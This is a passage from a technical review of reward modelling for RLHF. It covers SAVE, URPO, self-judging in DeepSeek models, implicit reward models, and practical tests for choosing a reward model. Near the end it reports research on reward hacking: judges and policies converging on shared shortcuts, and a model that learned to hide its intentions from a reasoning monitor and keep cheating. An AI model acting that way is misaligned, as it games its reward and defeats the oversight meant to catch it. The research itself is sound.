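SAVE, the method in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, keeps the reward model separate from the policy's internals. Wang and colleagues start with a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, and add a second output that predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. SAVE treats responses that score above this predicted average as good and those that score below it as bad. At each step, the policy writes 16 responses to each prompt. SAVE drops those with scores close to the predicted average, then trains the reward model to push the remaining high scores above the average and the low scores below it. The updated reward model scores the responses again, and GRPO trains the policy on the new scores.

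Suppose the predicted average is 5 and four responses score 7, 6.5, 5.2 and 3. At the start of training, SAVE drops responses that score within about 1.1 of the average, so it ignores the third response and treats the first two as good and the last as bad. The margin narrows steadily and reaches zero halfway through the run, after which SAVE uses every response.

Wang and colleagues designed the predicted average to avoid a weakness of R2M's method, which pairs the highest and lowest scores. In one of their examples, the policy gives two correct answers to a question about the topic of a passage, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography". They score 7.469 and 7.719, so pairing them would teach the reward model that the first answer is worse. SAVE treats both as good because they score above the predicted average of 5.375.

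This makes the update less noisy but doesn't show when the reward model is wrong. If the response that scored 7 is padded and the one that scored 3 is short and correct, SAVE makes the error larger. Wang and colleagues argue that policy training finds responses that the reward model scores wrongly, which makes them useful training data. They prove a version of this, assuming that policy training increases the reward model's errors. But SAVE's loss compares the reward model's scores with its own prediction, not with a human judgement, so lowering the loss needn't correct any of those errors.

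SAVE slightly improved the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks, from 76.0 to 76.7 when Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was the policy and to 77.3 with the stronger Qwen3-4B-Instruct. But accuracy on the human-preference benchmark from Preference Proxy Evaluations fell from 68.4 to 67.5 with the first policy and rose only to 68.6 with the second. Of the six, that benchmark most directly measures what people like.

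Much of the average gain didn't require updating the policy. When Wang and colleagues froze the policy and updated only the reward model, the averages were 76.4 and 76.5. Updating the policy as well therefore added 0.3 points in one case and 0.8 in the other, and nearly two-thirds of the 0.8 came from one benchmark, JudgeBench. All six benchmarks use fixed sets of responses from other models, so they don't measure whether the reward model became better at judging the policy's current responses.

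Wang and colleagues also used GRPO to compare SAVE with R2M. They used the same public reward model as the starting point, and GPT-4.1-mini judged the policies on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult real-world requests:

| Reward model | AlpacaEval 2, Qwen2.5-3B | AlpacaEval 2, Qwen3-4B | Arena-Hard, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 15.4 | 50.0 | 31.9 |
| Original, frozen | 16.3 | 51.7 | 30.2 |
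| R2M | 17.5 | 52.0 | 32.6 |
| SAVE, updated during the run | 17.9 | 53.3 | 33.5 |
| SAVE's final reward model, frozen | 20.2 | 54.2 | 33.9 |

In tests by Wang and colleagues, R2M beat the frozen reward model on AlpacaEval 2 by only 1.1 points with Qwen2.5-3B and 0.3 with Qwen3-4B. Huang and colleagues had found a 3.1-point gain with GRPO on the same Qwen2.5-3B policy. The true benefit is uncertain because the two teams used different reward models and settings, and Wang and colleagues were promoting a competing method.

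The last row of the table is the most informative about matching. After SAVE finished, Wang and colleagues froze its reward model and used it to train a new policy from the beginning. This gave better results than updating the reward model alongside the policy. If SAVE worked by keeping the reward model matched to the policy, freezing it should have made the results worse. Instead, the reward model seems to have become slightly better in general. Part of the difference may also arise because a policy trained alongside the reward model spends its early steps with a less improved version.

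The chat gains reported so far for both R2M and SAVE rely on language model judges, which may share the reward model's biases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human preference studies would provide stronger evidence. SAVE modestly increased training time, from 26 to 29 hours, and peak GPU memory, from 50 to 62 gigabytes.

### Applying old human feedback to new responses

A preference label applies only to the two responses the annotator compared. Some kinds of human feedback are more reusable. A reference answer, for example, can help grade any number of new answers, as in PRIME.

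Written critiques can play a similar role. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a language model to compare two responses in a written critique and choose the better response. This judge is the policy in their experiment. Rewarding it only for correct choices gives a weak signal, because it can guess right half the time. They found that even leading models often made the right choice with a flawed critique (26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro).

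They therefore use HelpSteer3, a preference dataset in which people also explained their choices. GPT-5-mini extracts the main points from the human critique and the policy's critique and measures their overlap. If the policy chooses correctly and the overlap is more than half, it receives an extra reward. The same human critique can be used to grade each new critique the policy writes.

Most preference datasets have no critiques, so the researchers train a second model, MetaRM, on the examples that have them and use it to predict the reward on the rest. They keep updating MetaRM as the policy changes. As in SAVE and R2M, the reward model and policy learn together without anyone labelling new outputs. But here each update compares the policy's latest critiques with something a person wrote, so MetaRM can learn that a new kind of critique misses the point. The researchers report that this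 works about as well as having human critiques for every example.

A small test shows how much the human critique helps. The researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. GPT-5-mini agreed with 49% of these labels when it judged the critiques directly, and with 86% when it compared their main points with those of the human critique. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreement rose from 73% to 92%.

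This approach works best when people's reasons still apply to the new output. They usually do when the task is to judge a fixed pair of responses, because the pair's strengths and faults don't change. But a chat policy writes new responses with new faults, which critiques of earlier responses may not mention. For example, if no annotator ever saw an answer that ended with a follow-up question, the written feedback probably won't show whether people want one.

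## What is gained and lost when the policy judges its own responses?

A reward model can't fall behind the policy if the two are the same network, but it then shares the policy's mistakes as well as its knowledge. In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to answer prompts and grade its own answers, and it scored higher on chat than models trained with a separate judge. But it learned to grade from outside preference labels, and it graded poorly without them.

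### What a judge and a policy can share

Self-judging can involve three kinds of sharing, and a method may have any of them without the others.

- Shared initialisation is the closest form of lineage match. The judge and the policy start as copies of one model, and training then changes each copy separately.
- With shared weights, there is only one network, so every update to its answers can also change its verdicts.
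- With a shared training signal, the judge's own scores train both the judge and the policy, and no person, checking program or other model corrects them.

| Method | Same starting model | Same weights | What the judge learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-based reward models with a Tülu policy | Yes | No | GPT-4o's labels, public preference pairs or both |
| PRIME, started from the SFT model | Yes | No | A program that checks answers |
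| SAVE with a Qwen policy | No | No | Its own scores |
| URPO | Yes | Yes | Public preference data |

In SAVE, the reward model and policy share a training signal even though they come from different model families. URPO uses a single network for both roles, but the signal that teaches it to grade comes from outside the network. Evidence about one kind of sharing is therefore weak evidence about the others. For example, the Tülu experiment suggests that a shared starting model can help, but it doesn't test shared weights.

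### The case for one model

Lu and colleagues argue that a frozen judge creates a "competence mismatch". The policy keeps improving but the judge does not, so the judge eventually can't distinguish the policy's good answers from its very good ones. If one network both answers and grades, anything it learns about answering might also improve its grading.

Using a single network also meets Meta's requirement that the reward model have the policy's knowledge, and it leaves a team with one fewer model to train and hold in memory. But grading still takes compute. URPO's grading prompt contains eight responses of up to 4,096 tokens each, so the model may have to process about 33,000 tokens to score one group.

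The weak point of self-judging is its assumption that skill at answering carries over to grading. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained a judge from the policy's own 1.7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy hardly changed.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models*, released by Yuan and colleagues in 2024, was an early version of the idea. Their model writes several answers to a prompt and scores them itself, and training then favours the answers with the highest scores. The updated model writes and scores the answers in the next round. Its judging can also improve over the rounds, but Lu and colleagues note that judging may improve more slowly than answering, and that the gains then level off. In a later extension, meta-rewarding, the model also critiques its own judgments. This may catch careless grading, but a false belief that affects a judgment will probably affect the critique too.

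### How URPO trains both roles

URPO stands for Unified Reward & Policy Optimization. It uses GRPO on a mixture of three kinds of task:

- For maths and coding problems, the reward comes from a program that checks the answer.
- For preference data, the model reads a prompt with two or more responses and scores them. Its reward depends on how well the scores reproduce the labelled order.
- For open-ended prompts, the model writes eight responses, then reads all eight together and scores them. Those scores become the rewards.

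The reward for the preference task is a rank correlation, Kendall's τ:

$$R = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{sign}\big[(s_i - s_j)(g_i - g_j)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses, $s_i$ is the model's score for response $i$, and $g_i$ is that response's place in the labelled ranking, with higher values for better responses. Suppose the labelled ranking is A, B, C from best to worst, and the model's scores swap B and C. Two of the three pairs are in the right order and one is not, so the reward is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. The reward ranges from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one.

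The first 100 training steps leave out the open-ended prompts so that the model learns to grade before its grades are used as rewards. Training uses no KL penalty.

URPO's preference labels come from five public datasets, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer3, so they cover other models' responses and give no response match. The judge is the policy itself, which is the closest possible lineage match. It changes with every update, but the policy's new responses have no outside quality labels.

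### What the shared model gained

Lu and colleagues compared URPO with ordinary GRPO. In the baseline below, a separate, frozen judge provided the rewards for open-ended prompts. It had been trained on preference data to write scores in the same format. GPT-4o graded the chat answers.

| Starting model | Chat, before training | Chat, separate judge | Chat, URPO | Maths, separate judge | Maths, URPO |
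|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 41.6 | 42.2 | 44.8 | 32.7 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after SFT | 14.5 | 39.4 | 42.4 | 31.6 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-8B base | 20.8 | 36.8 | 39.3 | 39.8 | 39.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 28.7 | 36.2 | 41.5 | 26.4 | 27.4 |

OctoThinker is a version of Llama 3.1 with extra training on reasoning data. Lu and colleagues switched to it because the original Llama 3.1 8B was unstable during reinforcement learning and its performance collapsed.

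URPO consistently leads on chat, by 2.5 to 5.3 points. On maths, it gained 3.0 points with one starting model, while results with the others ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 1.0.

A better judge can't directly explain the maths gain, because a program graded the maths problems in both conditions. The URPO policy also practised grading other models' responses, which the baseline policy didn't. When Lu and colleagues removed the open-ended prompts, and therefore all the self-judging, the Qwen2.5-7B base model still reached a maths average of 35.0, keeping about four-fifths of the gain over the separate judge. Practice at grading therefore seems to have helped the model's reasoning.

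The chat result is confounded in the same way. A fairer baseline would keep the separate judge but give the policy the same grading practice, and Lu and colleagues don't report one. Self-judging did supply a useful signal, since leaving out the open-ended prompts lowered the chat score from 44.8 to 31.4. But the untrained model already scored 41.6, so including those prompts mostly prevented a decline.

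The model's own grading is a separate question. These are scores on the original RewardBench for Qwen2.5-7B models:

| Training data | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2 |
| Checkable problems and self-judged prompts | 62.4 |
| Preference data only (the separate judge) | 83.6 |
| Preference data and self-judged prompts | 84.7 |
| Preference data and checkable problems | 85.2 |

The mixture that scored 85.2 on RewardBench contains no self-judged prompts, yet Lu and colleagues present that score as evidence that URPO produces a better judge than the one it replaces. They give no RewardBench score for the full mixture, which produced the best policy. Preference data accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and self-judging did no visible harm. RewardBench uses other models' responses, so none of these scores measures how well the model grades its own.

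### From DeepSeek V3 to V4

DeepSeek has used self-judging in much larger models. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 gave feedback on its own answers to open-ended questions, based on a vote among several of its verdicts. On RewardBench, V3 averaged 87.0 with a single verdict, about the same as the best version of GPT-4o (86.7), and 89.6 with a vote among six.

On the reasoning questions, voting raised V3's score from 84.3 to 89.2. If errors in the six verdicts had been independent, a majority would have been right about 97% of the time. Most of V3's errors therefore seem to recur across verdicts, and voting can't remove those.

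A judge that writes an assessment before its score is called a generative reward model. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) introduced an earlier DeepSeek judge. Its prompt has the model propose criteria for the question, weight each one, and then score the responses from 1 to 10.

DeepSeek gave up conventional reward models for V4. Rules and test cases handle tasks that are easy to check. For all other tasks, the policy grades responses using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains its grading and answering together (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). DeepSeek claims that the model's reasoning makes the scores highly robust, and that a small but varied set of human annotations was enough.

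DeepSeek's account of the method doesn't support these claims with a comparison to a separate judge. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking reviews research that gives some reason for caution. Generative judges that reasoned before answering did better on validation tasks than judges that didn't, but the advantage shrank, and often reversed, when the judges were used to train a policy.

DeepSeek also used more than one policy at this stage of V4's training. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* explains that the company trained more than ten specialists, then trained one general model to match the relevant specialist's token probabilities on the general model's own responses. In this last stage, the general model therefore learns from the specialists rather than from its own grades. If each specialist graded its own responses, as DeepSeek's description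 suggests, the final model could still inherit mistakes that the specialists approved.

### A preference for familiar text

Shared initialisation alone may bias a judge. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly prefer text from their own base model's family, which is fairly convincing evidence of this. The researchers compared average ranks instead of scores because different reward models score on different scales. The responses also differed in quality, but that doesn't invalidate the comparison, because if Tülu's responses were simply better, every reward model should rank them higher, not just the Tülu-based ones.

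Reward models trained on the Tülu mixture, which includes some of Tülu's own responses, favoured Tülu's text more than those trained on Skywork data did. But the preference for the base model's text remained when Malik and colleagues grouped the reward models by training data.

A general liking for Tülu's text should largely cancel out when a Tülu policy writes all the responses. The danger is that the judge also prefers the policy's most typical responses to its less typical ones. As an illustration, suppose the score is the true quality $q$ plus a bonus, $b \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, for text that the starting model finds probable. The optimal policy for the penalised objective is then

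$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + b/\beta}\; e^{q(x,y)/\beta}$$

If $b$ equals $\beta$, training squares the starting probabilities before it takes quality into account. If two answers are equally good, but one is in the model's usual style and starts at 80% while the other is in an unusual style and starts at 20%, training moves them to about 94% and 6%. With no KL penalty, as in URPO, the optimal policy would write only in the usual style.

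Shared errors are a more serious worry. Suppose seven of a model's eight answers to a coding question rely on the false assumption that a certain sorting function leaves the original list unchanged, while the eighth copies the list first. A judge that makes the same error may mark the eighth answer down for an unnecessary step, and training would then make the only correct answer rarer.

This matters more when the judge's errors overlap more with the policy's. If a policy is wrong on 20% of questions and its judge misses a fifth of those errors, the judge approves wrong answers on 4% of questions. If the judge makes all the same factual mistakes as the policy, that could rise to 20%.

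The ranking test doesn't show that a preference for familiar text harms a trained policy, because it didn't involve training one. In the same researchers' PPO runs, the Tülu policy did best with Tülu-based reward models, so any harm from the preference was too small to cancel those models' advantage. But the models had learned from outside labels, which could have corrected some of the errors they shared with the policy, and a judge that learns only from its own scores lacks that correction.

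### Rewards read from the model's own probabilities

A language model can also judge a response without writing a verdict, because its probabilities define a reward. In PRIME, for example, a response scores higher the more probable it is under the trained model relative to the reference model. A model used this way is called an implicit reward model. An explicit reward model has the usual separate scoring layer, which takes the network's hidden states as input.

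*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares implicit and explicit reward models. Both can start from the same language model and learn from the same data with the same loss, and differ only in how they compute the reward. The implicit model still tends to generalise worse. The main finding, supported by theory and experiments, is that it relies more on superficial features of individual tokens. It often does worse than the explicit model when the wording changes, and also on data like its training data.

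An implicit reward model may generalize less well to rewordings than an explicit one because it computes its score from the probabilities of a response's particular words. Suppose annotators prefer "The museum shuts at five" to an answer with the wrong time. Training an implicit reward model on that pair makes those words more probable. "Closing time is 5 p.m." contains almost none of them, so its score may hardly rise. The two sentences probably have similar hidden states, so an explicit reward model that learns to score one highly is likely to score the other highly too.

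A policy's wording changes as it trains, which affects how well a reward model matches it. PRIME's reward model is implicit, so its constant updates may matter more than they would for an explicit one.

The weakness that Razin and colleagues identify in implicit reward models comes from reading the reward off token probabilities. The same paper challenges another explanation, that these models struggle where writing a correct answer is harder than recognising one because they can generate answers as well as judge them. The result is therefore not an argument against using one model to generate and judge answers. It also doesn't apply directly to URPO and DeepSeek V4, which write out their scores instead.

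### When the judge and the policy adapt only to each other

Wang and colleagues warn that a judge and a policy can come to rely on the same shortcuts if nothing outside the pair corrects them. For example, a judge might give full marks to any answer with headings and a confident conclusion, and the policy might learn to write only answers like that. All eight answers in a group would then get the same score, so GRPO would get no training signal from them. The policy would stop improving at the maximum reward, even though its answers may be poor.

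A shared training signal makes this possible, whether or not the policy and the reward model share weights. For example, when Huang and colleagues updated a separate reward model's scoring layer using only that model's own rankings, the policy's summaries got much worse.

The survey's evidence for the danger is the URPO run without preference data, which scored 62.4 on RewardBench. The model's grading improved by about 5 points from the base model's 57.2 rather than collapsing, but it never became good. Lu and colleagues don't report how well that model answered prompts, so the run doesn't show how such a judge affects a policy. They conclude that self-generated rewards aren't enough to produce a reliable judge, at least from a base model. A model with more post-training might do better, since Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 78.5.

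Adding outside labels is the remedy with the best evidence. When both mixtures included self-judged prompts, replacing the checkable problems with preference data raised the RewardBench score from 62.4 to 84.7. The gains leveled off quickly, and in the mixtures without self-judging, doubling the share of preference data added only 0.2 points.

Checkable answers are only a limited safeguard against poor grading. The mixture that scored 62.4 contained many maths and coding problems with reliable rewards, and the model still graded badly. A checker can establish that an answer is wrong, but not whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is appropriate. Adding checkable problems to preference data raised the score slightly, from 83.6 to 85.2.

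Wang and colleagues describe another approach, called APO, which trains the reward model to resist the policy's current exploits while training the policy to raise the score the reward model gives it. APO doesn't need new human labels at every step, but the two models have opposing objectives, so it loses the simplicity of training a single model to do both jobs.

A team can also keep a second judge frozen and compare its scores with the policy's own. If the policy's grades keep rising and the second judge's don't, something has gone wrong. The problem may be the second judge, which can become less accurate as the policy's responses move away from the data the judge was trained on. People would have to label some of the disputed responses to find out which judge is wrong. Leaving the second judge out of the reward is safer. In an experiment by Baker and colleagues that the survey reviews,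 a monitor that read a coding model's reasoning was good at catching reward hacking. Once training rewarded the model for satisfying the monitor, the model could learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

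## How can a team choose and test a reward model for its own policy?

Public benchmarks can rule out weak reward models, but they can't reliably choose between decent ones for reinforcement learning. To choose between those, a team has to test them on its own policy's responses and then in a short training run. Both tests need far less compute than a full run, and the main expense is the labels.

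### What benchmark scores predict

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy it trains. They built ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies for it, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they compared the gain in gold reward from training a policy on the proxy with the gain from training on the gold reward directly. If direct training gains 2 points and training on the proxy gains 1.5, the proxy-trained policy has achieved 75% of the gain from direct training.

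Accuracy on the original RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this percentage for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy still produced policies of quite different quality.

The researchers then replaced RewardBench's responses, which come from many models, with responses from one model at a time. The policy started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, so the second row shows results on the policy's own responses.

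| Source of the test responses | Correlation, best-of-N | Correlation, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (many models) | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |

Testing on the policy's own responses gave the best predictions for PPO and the worst for best-of-N, though the PPO advantage is within the margin of error. Wen and colleagues conclude that a test may not need responses from the policy. This may not hold for reward models from different sources, because the ten they tested had the same starting model and differed only in how many labels were wrong. Wrong labels probably make a reward model worse on every model's responses. In the Pythia experiments, where the reward models had learned from different responses, the one with the highest accuracy on other models' text trained the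 worst policy.

The choice of prompts had a clearer effect. Accuracy predicted the PPO results less well as the researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite a larger share of the test prompts. This is a good reason to take test prompts from the set that reinforcement learning will use.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge the trained policies. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes 16,038 human preferences between responses from 20 models. To check the benchmark, they used each of nine public reward models to choose preference pairs from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's responses to 8,000 prompts. They trained a copy of Llama on each set of pairs with DPO, then put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes.

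Accuracy on the human preferences was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. Among these nine strong reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse policies. Larger reward models did not reliably produce better policies either, since the largest, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy.

But with only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues found that correlation by comparing many measures. The policies were also similar in quality, with the best expected to beat the worst in about 56% of votes. DPO uses only the order of the scores, so the experiment can't show whether the benchmark predicts the results of reinforcement learning, where reward variance matters too. Malik and colleagues later found that this benchmark also failed to predict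 how badly the Llama-based reward models would train a Tülu policy.

A reward model's weakest categories were slightly more informative than its average. When Frick and colleagues ranked the reward models by their lower category scores, the correlation rose, but only from 0.77 to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, draws on similar evidence to propose leaderboards that look for shortcomings instead of averaging scores. A team whose policy will answer medical questions should care more about a reward model's medical accuracy than its average score.

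### Why accuracy is not enough

Wen and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which a reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions. If $\rho$ is the correlation between score and true quality, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

and selecting responses that score one point higher raises their true quality by $\rho^2$ points on average. At 65% accuracy, the true gain is about 0.21 points for each point of score. At 75% it is 0.5, and at 90% it is 0.9.

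In this case, optimisation gives disappointing results but never makes the responses worse. Real reward models can do more damage because their errors depend on what the policy writes. In the best-of-N experiments, gold reward barely declined with some reward models as selection became stronger, but clearly declined with others of similar accuracy, so accuracy alone couldn't distinguish the two groups.

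*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) objects to accuracy for a related reason. Accuracy counts every disagreement with the true reward as harmful, but errors differ in how they affect policy training. For example, overrating a response will change the policy's behaviour quickly if the policy writes it often, but may do nothing if the policy never writes it.

### Copying the recipe

Malik and colleagues advise teams to use the recipe of the top reward model on RewardBench 2 in their own pipeline rather than download the model itself. A team would start from its own SFT model and train it with the leading reward model's preference data and settings. This keeps the reward model and the policy in the same lineage while using what other developers have learned.

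Their benchmark results suggest two training choices a team could copy. Combining the Tülu and Skywork data mixtures gave higher scores than using either alone, whichever starting model they used. Training for two epochs also sometimes helped, and eight of the 18 best reward models in their comparison were trained that way, although many developers stop after one epoch to avoid overfitting.

But the recipe that scores best on the benchmark may not train the best policy. Among the nine matched reward models in the Tülu experiment, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result was about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few runs. A borrowed recipe also comes with preference data made of responses that the team's policy didn't write. If none of those responses resemble the policy's own text, the team should add pairs that do. It then still has to choose among several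 plausible candidates.

### A test on the policy's own responses

A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside prompts from the reinforcement learning set that no candidate has trained on. Sample ten responses to each from the current policy, with the same settings as in training.
2. Pick two responses to each prompt at random and label the better one.
3. Score every response with each candidate. Calculate on-policy accuracy from the labelled pairs and reward variance from all ten responses.
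4. Use the best two or three candidates in short pilot runs.
5. During each pilot, compare the reward model's scores with an independent judge's as the policy moves away from its starting point.

A team can first check its software by scoring the same hundred responses with both its evaluation code and its training code. The scores should match, and a difference would reveal the kind of formatting error that may have affected the Llama-based reward models.

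Labels are easiest to get when a program can check the answers. For each prompt, Frick and colleagues sampled 32 responses from the same model. They discarded most prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct, then paired correct responses with incorrect ones. A team can do this with its own policy, without annotators. For other prompts, people or a strong model must choose the better response.

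Even a good reward model's results may look low. On Frick and colleagues' correctness pairs, the best reward model averaged 69%, and ArmoRM, the gold reward in the Pythia experiments, averaged 61%. On their human preference data, the best reward model agreed with people 67% of the time, and even a combination of strong language model judges reached only 69%.

Mistakes in the labels also lower the measured accuracy. Suppose a reward model is right on 75% of pairs and annotators mislabel 20% at random. It will agree with the labels on 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of pairs. A team can roughly estimate the label noise by having two annotators label some of the same pairs.

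### How many pairs to label

If a reward model ranks a proportion $p$ of $n$ independent pairs correctly, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 65% accuracy on 1,000 pairs, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 1,000), or about 1.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 62% to 68%. With 250 pairs, the standard error doubles to about 3 points, so the test could identify a reward model that is close to guessing but could not distinguish between two whose accuracies differ by 3 points.

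Testing every candidate on the same pairs makes comparisons more precise. Suppose one reward model scores 66% and another 63% on the same 1,000 pairs, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of those pairs. The standard error of the 3-point difference is then about 1.4 points, compared with 2.1 if each model were tested on a separate set of 1,000 pairs.

These figures assume that each pair comes from a different prompt. Ten pairs from the same prompt are partly redundant, because a reward model that handles the prompt badly may get most of them wrong. If the correlation between results from the same prompt is 0.2, then 1,000 pairs from 100 prompts give only about as much information as 360 independent pairs, and the standard error rises to 2.5 points.

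Wen and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of responses, more responses per prompt usually predicted policy quality better than more prompts did. But ranking five responses takes more comparisons than ranking two. When they fixed the number of comparisons instead, the extra responses gave no significant advantage for PPO. So if labels are the main cost, one pair per prompt is a sensible default.

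A team should spend some of its labelling budget on the policy's better responses. In the same study, accuracy predicted PPO results best when the test pairs compared high-quality responses with middling ones, presumably because PPO moves the policy towards its best responses. For best-of-N, comparing middling responses with poor ones was more informative. A team could label 800 random pairs, then check for inflated scores by labelling another 200 pairs from responses that a candidate reward model scores highly. It should report the two results separately, because the second group doesn't represent the policy's usual output.

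### Measuring reward variance

Raw variances aren't comparable between reward models that score on different scales. A team can normalise them as Razin and colleagues did, by dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation over all the test responses before averaging the within-prompt variances.

For example, suppose two prompts have two responses each. Reward model A scores the first pair 1 and 3 and the second pair 5 and 7. Its total variance is 5, mostly because it scores the second pair higher. The variance within each prompt is 1, so the normalised value is 0.2. Reward model B scores both pairs 2 and 6. Its total variance is 4, all of it within prompts, so the normalised value is 1.

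Score variance is most useful for finding candidate reward models whose scores vary unusually little. High variance doesn't show that a reward model is good, because random scores have it too. A team should also check the variance on individual prompts, since an average can hide a group of prompts on which every response gets nearly the same score.

### The pilot run

On-policy accuracy at the start of training applies only to responses the policy already writes. Best-of-N gives a limited preview of what comes next. As Wen and colleagues explain, its KL divergence from the original policy, in nats, is

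$$\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Best-of-16 sampling produces a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats from the original policy, best-of-32 about 2.5, and best-of-1,000 only 5.9. Frick and colleagues say that sampling 32 responses produces a shift similar to PPO's, which may be true with a strong KL penalty. But with a very weak penalty, Wolf and colleagues' policies moved 50 to 200 nats from the SFT model. Testing a reward model on responses that far away requires a training run.

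In the pilot, the team should save several checkpoints and have an independent judge compare each checkpoint's responses with the starting policy's. Suppose the reward model's score rises steadily, but the win rate reaches 60% at a divergence of 5 nats and falls to 52% at 12 nats. The policy is then overoptimising, and the team should stop training earlier, strengthen the penalty or refresh the reward model. With 1,000 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a fall from 60% to 59% could easily be noise.

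The judge should have been trained on different labels from the reward model and preferably come from a different model family. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that when human approval is used both to train and to evaluate a system, failures in training and evaluation will be correlated. Likewise, if GPT-4o labelled the training pairs and also judges the pilot, it may approve the same responses that its labels led the reward model to overrate. Having people check a few hundred responses would help find such errors.

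A team should also compare candidates at the same KL divergence, as well as after the same number of steps. A reward model with high variance moves the policy faster, so it may look better early on only because its policy has moved further. A short pilot can also end before overoptimisation begins. One pilot with a weaker KL penalty should expose problems sooner, though they may be worse than any that would occur with the intended settings.

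### What the tests cost

Malik and colleagues report their computing costs, which allow a rough comparison. The pilot below assumes a tenth of a full run.

| Task | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Run RewardBench 2 on an 8B reward model | About 0.1 |
| Train an 8B reward model for one epoch | 64 |
| Run a short PPO pilot | 77 |
| Complete one PPO run | 768 |
| Train a 70B reward model for one epoch | 1,280 |

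One epoch of reward model training therefore takes a twelfth of the compute of a PPO run. Training three 8B candidates and running a pilot with each would take about 420 GPU-hours in total, a little over half of what one full run takes. Full runs with all three would take 2,304 GPU-hours, not counting reward model training. Scoring the more than 7,000 test responses in RewardBench 2 takes only about eight minutes.

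Training a larger, 70B reward model for one epoch takes as much compute as 1.7 of these PPO runs, so training several candidates or updating the reward model often would be hard to justify unless the policy is also large.

Labels can cost more than computing. If an expert needs five minutes per comparison, labeling 1,000 test pairs takes about 83 hours, and labeling 20,000 new training pairs takes almost 1,700. It therefore makes sense to pay people to label the test set first and to use a strong model to label most of the training data. If the test shows that an existing reward model already ranks the policy's responses well, the team may not need a new training set.

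### What developers publish

Recent training recipes give surprisingly little guidance on matching. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, summarise the main stages of several well-known models:

| Model | Stages after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI, December 2025) | DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards |
| MiMo Flash V2 (Xiaomi, January 2026) | About six specialist models, then distillation into one |
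| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI, January 2026) | Reinforcement learning on text and images together |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai, February 2026) | Reinforcement learning for reasoning, then agentic tasks, then general tasks |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia, June 2026) | Two rounds of distillation from more than ten specialists |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft, June 2026) | Three specialist runs, fine-tuning on their outputs, then a final run |

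The survey omits which model each of these reward models was initialized from, whose responses it learned from and how often the developers updated it. Older and less typical recipes are more informative. Meta initialized Llama 2's reward models from its chat model and collected new preferences weekly. DeepSeek V4's policy grades its own responses. For Llama 3, Meta used a reward model to filter responses over six rounds but did not use online reinforcement learning.

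The Allen Institute gradually removed the learned reward model from its training recipe. Its smaller OLMo 2 models used PPO with rewards from a checking program. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter version no longer needed a reward model after the switch to GRPO. Before the switch, the reward model was presumably still used only to initialise PPO's value network, which GRPO doesn't have.

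*Olmo 3* (2025) describes preference tuning followed by reinforcement learning, with no separate stage for training a reward model. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs need no judge because they treat a response from Qwen3-32B as better than one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. A GPT model judged another 125,000.

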